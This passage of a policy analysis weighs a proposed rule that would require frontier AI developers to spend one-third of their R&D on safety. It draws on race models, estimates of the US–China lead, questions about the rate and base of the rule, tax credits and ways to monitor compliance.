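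Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about speed. In their model, two firms can see each other's progress and change how fast they develop at any moment. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, but above it a disaster could end both firms' profits.

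The firms can race at top speed forever, or they can *pace*, moving up together with the threshold. Which of these can last depends on the hazard above the threshold. It also depends on the rate a at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and the rate b at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard doesn't change with distance above the threshold:

- below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms cannot keep pacing forever, because either would gain by racing;
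- between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, both racing and pacing can last;
- above (1 − g)a, pacing can last but permanent racing cannot.

With a = 2, b = 1 and a hazard of 0.4, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1.0 if safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The hazard is below both, so only racing lasts. If safety advances at 0.7 of top speed, the boundaries fall to 0.3 and 0.6. The hazard is then between them, and pacing becomes possible. A safety share that sped up safety research by that much could therefore lead firms to voluntarily slow from top speed to 0.7 of it.

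Gan's developers respond to better safety research by speeding up. His result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's mainly because only their model has a safe threshold. Their firms can avoid all danger by staying at the threshold, and they give up less growth by doing so when it rises faster. In Gan's model no speed is safe, so more safety knowledge only makes racing less dangerous. His developers also choose their shares once and can't respond to a rival that stops cooperating. Real developers can respond, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but nobody has identified a reliably safe level of capability, which favours Gan's.

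Even on the hopeful account, a rule might not be enough. When both racing and restraint are possible outcomes, a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. In the version where the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, faster safety progress never rules out racing entirely. Firms that start far above the threshold also race, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. A rule would therefore have a better chance of producing restraint if it took effect early.

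Information helps in this model, contrary to the finding of Armstrong and colleagues. A firm that can hide its newest systems for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh's setting is more realistic on this point because developers release new models every few months and adjust to one another. Audited compute reports, which a spending share would need anyway, could therefore help sustain pacing as well as enforce the share.

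Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, doubts that danger affects the race at all. In that model, a developer suffers the catastrophe whether it or its rival causes it. The loss is therefore the same whether the developer deploys first or waits, so it doesn't affect the choice. A safety share could lower the risk without changing the pace of the race. This argument is persuasive if a rival is about to deploy regardless, but less so earlier, when a developer can still reduce the total danger by holding back.

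Tan proposes heavy liability for unsafe deployment and a requirement that the winner share its prize, both of which change the reward for being first. Gan finds that publishing all capability findings immediately would also end the contest, because nobody could get ahead, though it would give foreign rivals the same findings. Publishing only safety findings would not have that effect.

### A safety floor on the wrong company

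A safety requirement can also reduce safety if it covers the wrong part of the industry. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a company that creates a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They share the revenue from the finished product. Each can pay to make the product safer, and the creator moves first.

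The simplest version of their game shows how the rule backfires. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the two companies split equally, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product's safety is 1.0 and each company earns 0.75.

Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.9. The creator knows the specialist must reach 0.9 regardless, so it adds no safety itself and earns 0.90. The specialist does all the safety work and earns 0.09, which is still better than leaving the market. The rule therefore lowers the product's safety from 1.0 to 0.9.

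The problem disappears if the creator must also meet a floor. If the creator must reach 0.55 and the finished product 1.1, each company adds 0.55 and earns about 0.80. Both are better off than without regulation, and the product is safer, because neither can leave the work to the other.

A required spending share for frontier developers applies to the creators, so it avoids this problem. In a numerical example with one creator and three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that a safety floor on the creator alone slightly improved safety in all three markets. A compromise that exempted frontier developers and put a light requirement on the businesses that adapt their models would risk the problem. However, the floors in the example apply to the safety of the product, and a developer could meet a spending share without making its product safer.

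### When the race slows

A required safety share slows development most directly when compute is scarce. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms with scarce resources that they can use only for speed or safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.) A binding safety share must slow these firms, because any resources they add to safety come out of speed. Developers with valuable customers and little spare compute would be in much the same position, so the forecast of a 1.8-month delay is most credible for them.

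The slowdown shrinks if developers can take compute from customers or buy more. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that greater resources per firm always bring AGI sooner but can raise or lower the risk when it arrives, depending on market size. If a rule led developers to raise their R&D budgets to protect capability work, it could make them safer at today's level of capability while barely delaying the most dangerous systems.

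The number of developers may matter more than the safety share. In Gan's model, with two racing developers instead of three, development takes 27.7 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent, about the same as when three developers must each spend 25 percent on safety. With four, development takes 14.6 months and the chance is 81 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. A required safety share could therefore slow the race considerably if it discouraged a serious new competitor, or speed it up if a generous exemption encouraged entry.

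Any slowdown would probably be larger in the first years of the race than near the end. While the prize is distant, a developer needs paying customers to fund its research and is unlikely to stop serving them to gain a few weeks. Near the end, the prize could be worth more than a year of sales, and the developer would behave more like those in Gan's model, which leaves out customers. The rule would then still increase safety research but do little to delay the most capable systems.

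## Testing whether partial coverage changes who leads

A one-third rule does not change developers' ranking if it covers all of them and they start out alike. In practice, developers already spend different shares on safety and the rule would not cover some competitors, either of which can change who leads.

### Among covered developers

Suppose that three developers each have 55 units of R&D compute and put 9.1, 20 and 33.3 percent of it into safety. If their R&D budgets stay the same, a one-third rule cuts their capability work by 26.7, 16.7 and 0 percent. Gan's equation for development time and his contest formula give these results:

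| Present safety share | Capability work, before and after | Months of development, before and after | Chance of the prize, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 50 → 36.7 | 18.0 → 19.8 | 35.4% → 33.3% |
| 20% | 44 → 36.7 | 18.7 → 19.8 | 33.6% → 33.3% |
| 33.3% | 36.7 → 36.7 | 19.8 → 19.8 | 31.0% → 33.3% |

Before the rule, the developer that spends most on safety finishes last, and afterwards all three developers are level. A legislature may want this result because a developer could then spend more on safety, up to the required share, without falling behind a covered rival.

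Developers with small safety budgets may call it unfair that they would have to cut capability work while a competitor cut nothing. They may get more out of each dollar, or their models may need less testing. Their complaint would be harder to dismiss if that competitor had lobbied for the law or helped define what counts as safety work.

The effect would probably be small today, since no leading developer seems to spend close to 20 percent on safety. A developer spending 3 percent would cut capability work by 31 percent, and one spending 12 percent would cut it by 24 percent. If their R&D budgets were equal, the first would lose a head start of only about half a month over the second.

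### When the rule covers only one developer

Suppose three identical developers are racing and the rule covers only one. The covered developer finishes 1.8 months late, while its rivals stay on schedule. With Gan's sensitivity of 0.075 a month, the delay multiplies its odds against each rival by about 0.87. Its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3 percent to 0.87/(0.87 + 1 + 1), or about 30.4 percent. If the sensitivity is twice as high, the chance falls to about 27.7 percent.

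The result also depends on how the developer adjusts its budget. With a price elasticity of −0.5, it spends more to protect capability work, finishes 0.9 months late and keeps a 31.9 percent chance. With an elasticity of −2, it finishes about 3.7 months late and its chance drops to 27.5 percent. A developer that fears being overtaken is more likely to have the smaller loss, as long as it can get the chips.

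These losses look modest partly because Gan's formula describes a market in which customers can still switch to a later model. If the first developer to finish took everything, a developer in an otherwise exactly even race would lose if it were delayed. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more.

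A delay matters more when leads are short. A developer seven months ahead would still be more than five months ahead after losing 1.8 months, but one a month ahead would fall behind.

The delay also matters more when better models speed up research, as they do in Gan's equations, because a gap of a few weeks then becomes a larger and larger gap in capability. On his 0-to-1 scale, the full-speed developers are at 0.10 after six months and the delayed one is at 0.08. When the others reach 1 at month 18, the delayed developer is at 0.64. It needs less than two more months to reach 1, but during that time its rivals have far stronger systems. If they can use those systems to lock in customers or gain some other lasting advantage, the contest formula understates how much the delay hurts the developer.

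### How rivals respond to one developer's restraint

Gan also calculates how the risk changes when one of three developers slows down and the other two adjust. Safety spending stays at 5 percent of compute in every case.

| Restrained developer's capability share | Rivals' capability share | Chance of catastrophe, one restrained | Chance of catastrophe, all restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
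| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Restraint by one developer has only 27 to 30 percent of the effect of the same restraint by all three. Even when one developer nearly stops capability work, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent.

The rivals slow down because they become more likely to win, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe. But better odds also encourage them to speed up, because a developer with a one-in-three chance of winning gains more from extra speed as its chance approaches one in two. Gan finds that, near an even race, rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times as large as the rest of a developer's value, where N is the number of developers, and speed up if it is smaller. For three developers the threshold is three, which is exactly the ratio he assumes, so a small cut by one developer would hardly affect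 the others.

A one-third rule is a much smaller restraint than those in the table, but it also adds safety research. Under Gan's risk equations, the chance of catastrophe is about 68 percent if the rule covers one developer and its rivals don't react, and 47 percent if it covers all three. Covering one developer achieves about a quarter of the reduction from covering all three. It could achieve more if that developer published its safety findings and the others used them.

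### Leaders, laggards and recklessness

Changes in position may also affect how careful developers are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that must decide whether to deploy a powerful technology before they have learned to make it safe. A state that is far behind has little chance of winning even if it takes risks, so it waits. A state that is closer may take the risk if it strongly fears its rival's victory, because otherwise it will probably lose.

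Slowing the leader can therefore raise or lower the danger. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, narrowing the gap tempts the laggard to use a technology it would have left alone. If they are very hostile and the laggard is already capable enough to gamble, the danger falls once it catches up, because it no longer has to cut corners to compete. A required safety share for American developers would narrow the gap with Chinese developers in both cases. Whether that is dangerous depends on how hostile the two countries are and how capable the laggard is, as well as on who is ahead.

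Some experimental evidence also suggests that falling behind encourages risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. An unsafe move earned the player more immediately but raised their own chance of a setback after winning or tying. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move when they were behind or when their opponent had just done so.

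This is fairly weak evidence about companies. Fernández Domingos and Han planned to test whether players took fewer risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 percent instead of 60, and whether their attitudes to risk predicted their choices. Neither prediction held, and they found the effect of position only when they explored the data afterwards. That effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The game also had no customers, regulators or harm to outsiders.

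### How large the present leads are

Whether 1.8 months matters depends on how far ahead the covered developers are. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, based on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A one-third rule would use up about a quarter of the average American lead and nearly half of the smallest.

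Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are closer. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The gap matters for partial coverage because a developer outside the rule can start from an open-weight model without doing the research behind it.

The number of months that the 8 points represent is also uncertain. Epoch AI reports that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take almost seven months, not four. Scores jump when new models are released, so the estimate depends on which releases one compares. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that matching a trailing model with the next leading model above or below it makes the estimate too low or too high,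 and prefers to compare smooth trends. The delay from a one-third rule is worth about 2 points on the index, which is small compared with these uncertainties.

Other measures differ even on who has led. In Epoch AI's data, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. But Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concludes that the gap between the two countries "has effectively closed" and that they have traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today (2026). Anthropic's best model was 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. Converting that difference in scores into months would require knowing how fast scores were rising.

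All these comparisons have other limits. They leave out unreleased models, and a developer can tune a model to do well on familiar tests. An average since 2023 doesn't show today's gap. Two developers with equally good models may also have very different amounts of compute for building the next ones, which matters a great deal for whether a lead lasts.

### Whether there is a lead to spend

Opponents of a national rule argue that it hands the lead to developers that care less about safety. If those developers finished first, the most powerful systems would come from the companies that had done the least to control them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a version of this argument. It accepts that regulation can sometimes stop competitors from cutting corners, but says this is hard to do across national borders and warns that those willing to ignore safety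 may finish first. Tan cites strategists who go further and call rigorous safety testing a tax that the United States cannot afford in its race with China.

Few governments could offer reassurance by pointing to similar rules abroad. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to require some practices by law.

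Supporters reply that the leader is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead for safety. A delay of 1.8 months is smaller than the smallest gap in Epoch AI's record. A follower that depends on copying also slows down when the leader does, because it has less to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this with a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. Each month the follower closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap by copying and adds some progress of its own. Copying accounts for 81 percent of its progress at first, but contributes less as the gap narrows. The follower therefore needs 12 months, twice its original lag, to catch a leader that has stopped completely.

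In this scenario the leader keeps its lead as long as it puts at least about 0.85 percent of its compute into capability work. A one-third rule leaves the reference developer with 36.7 percent for capability work, far above that minimum. But the result depends on Gan's assumption that the follower's own research is very weak, equal to what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its compute.

The result is very different if the follower does its own research. Suppose it starts six months behind, copies nothing and has half the leader's research compute. Under Gan's equations, it finishes in month 24, more than four months after a leader slowed by the one-third rule. If it instead has as much research compute as the leader had before the rule, it finishes after 19.7 months, slightly ahead of the slowed leader at 19.8. Without the rule, the leader would have finished 1.7 months ahead.

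The case for a national rule is therefore much stronger if American developers keep a large advantage in compute, and export controls matter more to that case than the latest benchmark scores. On present evidence, the United States probably would not lose its lead under a rule that covered every American frontier developer. A rule that left out one or two of them could more easily change which American company leads, since those companies are closer to one another.

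Developers pay attention to their rivals' positions. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises for dangerous models, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

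The change gives some support to both sides. Even Anthropic decided that it couldn't stop while a rival was close behind, which is what opponents of a national rule fear. But by making a decision to stop depend on the size of its lead, the company also treated a lead as something it might give up for safety. The change is weaker evidence about a spending share, which slows capability work without stopping it. Anthropic also benefits from a condition that lets it keep going, and it has wide discretion in judging its own lead because published estimates differ by several months.

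### What international coverage would change

Extending the rule to other countries would stop their developers from gaining ground, but it might matter more for the safety of the systems they build. Gan compares a full-speed race between two countries with one where the leader moves 25 percent of its compute from customers to safety. If the danger ends for both countries when the first one finishes development, the extra safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 57 percent. If the follower's danger continues until it finishes too, the chance is 99 percent with or without the extra work.

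The gap between those results is probably the strongest argument for international coverage. The first case requires the winner to make the follower's systems harmless, for example through a defensive intervention, which Gan assumes instead of deriving. In the second case, the outcome depends on the follower's own safety work. If the leader keeps 25 percent of its compute in safety and cuts capability work to 7.7 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 90 percent when the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader would at its normal safety share, and 51 percent when it learns at that full rate. If the slower follower also adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the chance falls to 35 percent. Sharing safety findings abroad could therefore provide some of the benefit of a treaty.

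Most of Gan's paper concerns a stronger agreement, in which two countries pause capability work but continue safety research. A 12-month joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent, barely better than the 29 percent from a pause by the leader alone. If the leader paused alone for longer, the follower would overtake it, but a joint pause can continue. A 24-month joint pause lowers the chance to 7 percent if the first country to finish ends the danger for both.

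Such an agreement becomes harder to maintain over time, for the following reasons:

1. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes work can advance faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two.
2. The less time the other country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating. At the start, in Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough.
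3. Each country accepts monitoring only while it costs less than the country gains from cooperating. With Gan's invented payoffs and costs, that stops being true when the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

The pause agreement could last longer if both countries also committed to doing equal safety research. This would make cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, so they would be willing to pay for more monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement can then last until month 25.5, assuming inspectors can verify the safety work along with the pause at little extra cost.

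Closely matched rivals would find it harder to start an agreement. If the follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it can catch a paused leader in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement at Gan's baseline monitoring cost. If Stanford's researchers are right that the gap has closed, a national rule would be riskier and an international one harder to enforce.

An international spending share would burden each country less than a pause. A country that secretly ignored a one-third rule would gain about 1.8 months over the 18-month period, so it would have less reason to cheat than under a pause. But inspectors would have a harder job, because they would have to distinguish safety work from capability work inside a foreign company's data centres, rather than just find out whether large capability projects are running.

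The leader might also have to offer something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The paper finds that such pacts can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of leading are high, whether they hold depends on how far behind the laggard is.

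## Choosing the rate, the base and the threshold

The size of a one-third spending requirement depends on its base. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, one-third of R&D compute was about $2.0 billion, one-third of all compute was $3.0 billion and one-third of revenue was $5.4 billion. Lawmakers therefore have to choose the rate and the base together.

### The rate

Bengio and colleagues gave no calculation for one-third, and the estimates so far give no specific reason to choose it either. The next table applies Gan's risk equations to the reference case at four rates. It assumes that every developer complies without changing its R&D compute or customers' compute.

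| Required share of R&D | Change in capability work | Months of development | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | | 18.0 | 75% |
| 10% | −1% | 18.1 | 74% |
| 20% | −12% | 18.7 | 61% |
| 33.3% | −27% | 19.8 | 47% |
| 50% | −45% | 21.5 | 31% |

The risk falls steadily as the rate rises, with no bend at one-third. If these equations were right and catastrophe were the only concern, the best rate would be well above that. But the equations leave out relabelling and the shortage of safety researchers, and both problems get worse as the rate rises. On these numbers, a 20 percent rule looks attractive because it achieves half the risk reduction of a one-third rule with 0.7 months of delay instead of 1.8.

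Economists have also approached the question from the other end, by asking how much safety is worth to the people at risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derives an optimal amount for a whole country, counting only people now alive. His main case works as follows:

1. With no spending, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Money can remove at most half of that risk.
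2. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. People will have fewer years left when the danger arrives, and Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, so the figure falls to about 122 years.
3. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. Spending another year's GDP removes half of what is left, and so on.
4. The country keeps spending until the next dollar buys less safety than the consumption it displaces is worth.

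Optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP in each of the ten years. It falls to 8.3 percent if the danger is half as large and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of it, and rises to 29.5 percent if people also give modest weight to future generations. Jones then drew random values for the uncertain assumptions 10 million times. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

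The 15.8 percent looks too high for the assumptions behind it. Over ten years, each person would give up about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000, to reduce the chance of dying by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The March 2025 version of the model seems to count the cost of only one of the ten years of spending. When all ten are counted, the first dollar spent yields safety worth about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend in the main case is zero. The corrected formula gives 15.8 percent again if the risk is 10 percent instead of 1 percent. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, so people who accept estimates like those still have a case for heavy spending.

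Even a correct share of national income could not be converted directly into a share of a developer's budget. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than 20 times what Anthropic was spending annually on R&D compute in early 2026. Jones's total could pay for any work that lowers the risk, whether by developers, governments or universities. It also depends on the size of the danger, whereas the amount required under a fixed share rises with a developer's budget. In his model, safety spending displaces consumption, but a spending rule would also displace capability work, which changes when the danger arrives. Jones says he can't give the exact right number, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school.

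### The base

A developer can comply by spending more on safety or by shrinking the base, the total against which the law measures safety spending. Developers could shrink each of the three candidate bases in different ways. The second column shows the rate at which each base would have required Anthropic to spend about $2.0 billion on safety in the first half of 2026.

| Base | Equivalent rate | How a developer could shrink it |
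|---|---|---|
| R&D | 33% | Do less capability work, or book research as product development |
| All compute | 22% | Serve fewer customers, or pay outside companies to run some of the work |
| Revenue | 12% | Delay sales, or give products away |

A developer can honestly shrink an R&D base only by doing less capability work, which many supporters of the rule want anyway. The weakness of this base is that the developer's own accountants decide where research ends and products begin. A law that uses all compute as the base avoids that problem, since an auditor needs only the total and the amount used for safety. But it encourages a developer to drop its least profitable customers, probably starting with free users.

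Revenue is the easiest base to audit but the least connected to danger. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and had no sales would owe nothing, and a developer with sales would owe nothing extra for doing more capability work. A legislature that wanted more safety research with as little delay as possible might see this as an advantage. For one that wants safety work to keep pace with capability work, R&D spending is the better base, especially if developers must also report their total compute, which would make a sudden reclassification of compute from "research" to "customers" visible.

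### Minimum shares for customers and safety

With an R&D base, a developer can still protect its capability work by taking compute from customers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) would prevent this with two minimums. Developers might have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability work.

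This is a far stronger measure than a one-third rule. Under Gan's equation, limiting capability work to 5 percent of compute would lengthen the 18 months of development to about 33. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which brings the estimate down to about 28 months. Customers would get more compute in the meantime. Anthropic gave paying and free customers at most 34 percent of its compute in the first half of 2026, so it would have to at least double their share.

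Lower minimums would also cap capability work. If the reference developer had to keep 45 percent of its compute for customers and 18.3 percent for safety, capability work could take at most 36.7 percent, whatever the developer's price elasticity. The developer could still expand capability work by buying more compute, because the cap limits only the share.

To avoid arguments over what counts as safety work, the proposal would require developers to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A developer that used that compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

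The proposal's authors list several drawbacks:

- A constant share gains most of its extra time while systems are still relatively weak. They would rather have the time late, when moving too fast is most dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research.
- Limits on compute don't reward particular precautions, such as withdrawing a model caught misbehaving or choosing a safer but more expensive design.
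- A developer could make its customer compute serve research, for instance by having an outside company generate training data and buying it back. The authors would ban such purchases, and also training on customers' data, and would place auditors inside the companies.
- Too much publication could make the safety research less useful, because developers would keep their best code and methods out of it.

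They think a limit on the risk each company may create, judged by outside assessors, would be better than compute shares if governments could run it well. But compute shares would be harder for a hostile or careless government to abuse, since the same percentages apply to every company. They suggest starting the safety minimum at about 5 percent, which is low enough to do little harm if developers used all of it for capability work, and raising it once the publication rules worked.

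### An allowance instead of an exemption

A developer that crosses a $1 billion exemption threshold has to move $242 million into safety at once. The jump disappears if the law applies the required share only to R&D above $1 billion, much as an income tax applies a higher rate only to income above a certain level.

| Yearly R&D | Safety required, exemption below $1 billion | Safety required, first $1 billion free | Share of R&D with the allowance |
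|---|---|---|---|
| $0.99 billion | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| $1.01 billion | $337 million | $3 million | 0.3% |
| $2 billion | $667 million | $333 million | 16.7% |
| $5 billion | $1.67 billion | $1.33 billion | 26.7% |
| $30 billion | $10 billion | $9.67 billion | 32.2% |

A developer with the reference safety share already spends $92 million on safety when its R&D reaches $1.01 billion, so under the allowance it doesn't have to spend more at that point. The requirement starts to bind at about $1.38 billion of R&D and then tightens gradually. A developer never has to give up capability work because its budget grew, so it gains very little by staying just under $1 billion.

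The allowance reduces required safety spending by up to $333 million per developer. That hardly matters for a developer with a base of $30 billion, where a rate of 34.5 percent would make up the difference, but it halves the requirement for one with a base of $2 billion, which may be catching up fast. The law would also have to count affiliates together, as the state laws do, so that a company could not claim several allowances.

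The allowance could replace the revenue test in California's existing law, but probably not the compute test. National Law Review lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation under that law, which would be far too small to enforce a spending requirement. A developer with $30 billion of R&D would save more than $7 billion a year by ignoring a one-third rule, so the penalty would have to grow with the shortfall in safety spending.

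### Raising the rate in stages

A phased rule lets a growing developer comply without cutting capability work below its present level. Suppose the reference developer's R&D compute doubles each year, from 55 units to 110 and then 220, and the law requires 20 percent for safety after one year and one-third after two. Capability work rises from 50 units to 88 and then 147. Safety work rises from 5 units to 22 and then 73, almost fifteenfold in two years, so phasing does less to ease hiring for safety work than to limit cuts in capability work.

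Starting slowly could sacrifice much of the benefit, because safety research does the most good early. Members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates between 2027 and 2030 for fully automated software engineering. If a law took effect in 2028 and raised the required rate over four years, it would reach the full rate after all of those dates.

A short trial at a low rate could still be worthwhile if it measured how much of the safety work also makes models more capable, which is what lawmakers most need to know. Gan compares shares fixed in advance with shares chosen by a regulator that already knows how safety research works. When safety research doesn't advance capabilities, not knowing how productive it is adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the risk in the main case. When it does advance them, committing to a share in advance can add as much as 5.9 points.

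The rate could also depend on what other countries do. The AI Futures Project suggests tightening an American limit on risk if China adopts similar regulation and relaxing it if China speeds up. A spending share that worked the same way would protect the American lead and give China a reason to adopt a similar rule. But it would also lower safety spending just when the race became more dangerous, and American officials would have to judge how much safety work Chinese developers were doing.

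One compromise would require 20 percent unconditionally and raise the rate to one-third only as rivals accepted a comparable rule. The 20 percent requirement would shorten the American lead by less than a month. IFP (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. That work would have to come before any increase, because an unverifiable promise would be a poor reason to raise the rate.

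### Paying for the research instead

Governments could subsidise safety research to get more of it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a voluntary 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on such research than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public risk-management policy. The Treasury and the tax authorities would run the scheme, and it would expire after ten years. The group wanted Republicans to include it in that year's budget package, and Axios judged that lawmakers would prefer a financial incentive to new regulation. Congress does not appear to have adopted it.

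With the credit, a dollar of safety research costs the developer 75 cents and taxpayers pay the rest. A dollar of capability work still costs a dollar because it creates no duty to spend on safety, so the developer has no reason to move abroad or stay small. It also has no reason to slow down, and could put any money it saves into capability work.

The proposed 25 percent credit would leave developers far below one-third. A developer with $30 billion of R&D and the reference safety share spends $2.7 billion on safety. If its safety spending is inversely proportional to the after-credit price, the credit raises that spending to $3.6 billion, or about 12 percent of R&D. Reaching one-third without cutting capability work would take $13.6 billion of safety spending and, on the same assumption, an 80 percent credit. Taxpayers would then pay $10.9 billion a year for this one developer.

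It is also unclear how much tax the proposal would save a developer. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a developer with $40 million of qualifying research, applies the 25 percent to all of it, and describes the resulting $10 million as income exempt from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, that exemption would save $2.1 million, whereas an ordinary credit would save the full $10 million.

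If the credit applies to all qualifying research, the developer with $2.7 billion of safety spending could add $10 million and claim almost $680 million. Developers whose budgets were growing anyway would qualify every year without raising the share they spend on safety. Paying the credit only on the increase would cost far less, though a developer would then have a reason to spread its increases over several years. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable or transferable for developers that make losses and so owe no tax.

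A credit could still be useful alongside a spending rule. If it applied only to safety work above the required share, it would give developers a reason to spend more than the legal minimum.

### Signs that the rule is going wrong

The easiest failure to detect is safety shares falling to the legal minimum. It would show in each developer's audited yearly shares, which the public reporting that KALW describes in Becker's bill could supply. An industry average would not be enough, because it could rise while the developers with the highest shares cut back.

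Developers would have to report payroll, full-time staff and compute for safety work separately, because regulators could not tell from spending figures alone whether the money was going into higher pay. Regulators should compare the average pay of safety and capability researchers, since a general shortage of AI talent would raise both. They should also check whether universities and public institutes are losing safety staff.

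Developers clustering just below the threshold would be hard to detect in the records Congress is considering. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the pending FRONTIER Act would create a public registry of frontier developers, but only for those in its "large" tier or above. A spending law with a $1 billion threshold could require a short annual return from any developer above $500 million. A research budget that stayed at $950 million for two years while the developer's revenue or funding doubled would deserve a closer look. So would research contracts with companies the developer financed but did not control.

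To detect computing moving abroad, regulators would need to know where each developer was adding capacity, including rented chips. IFP's recommendation that the Commerce Department track where American chips are sold would help. Developers also build abroad for cheaper power and faster permits, so regulators should compare them with cloud companies that the rule doesn't cover. If the covered developers' share of capacity abroad rose much faster, the rule would be a likely cause. If the law counted research worldwide, regulators should instead look for exempt rivals expanding faster than before.
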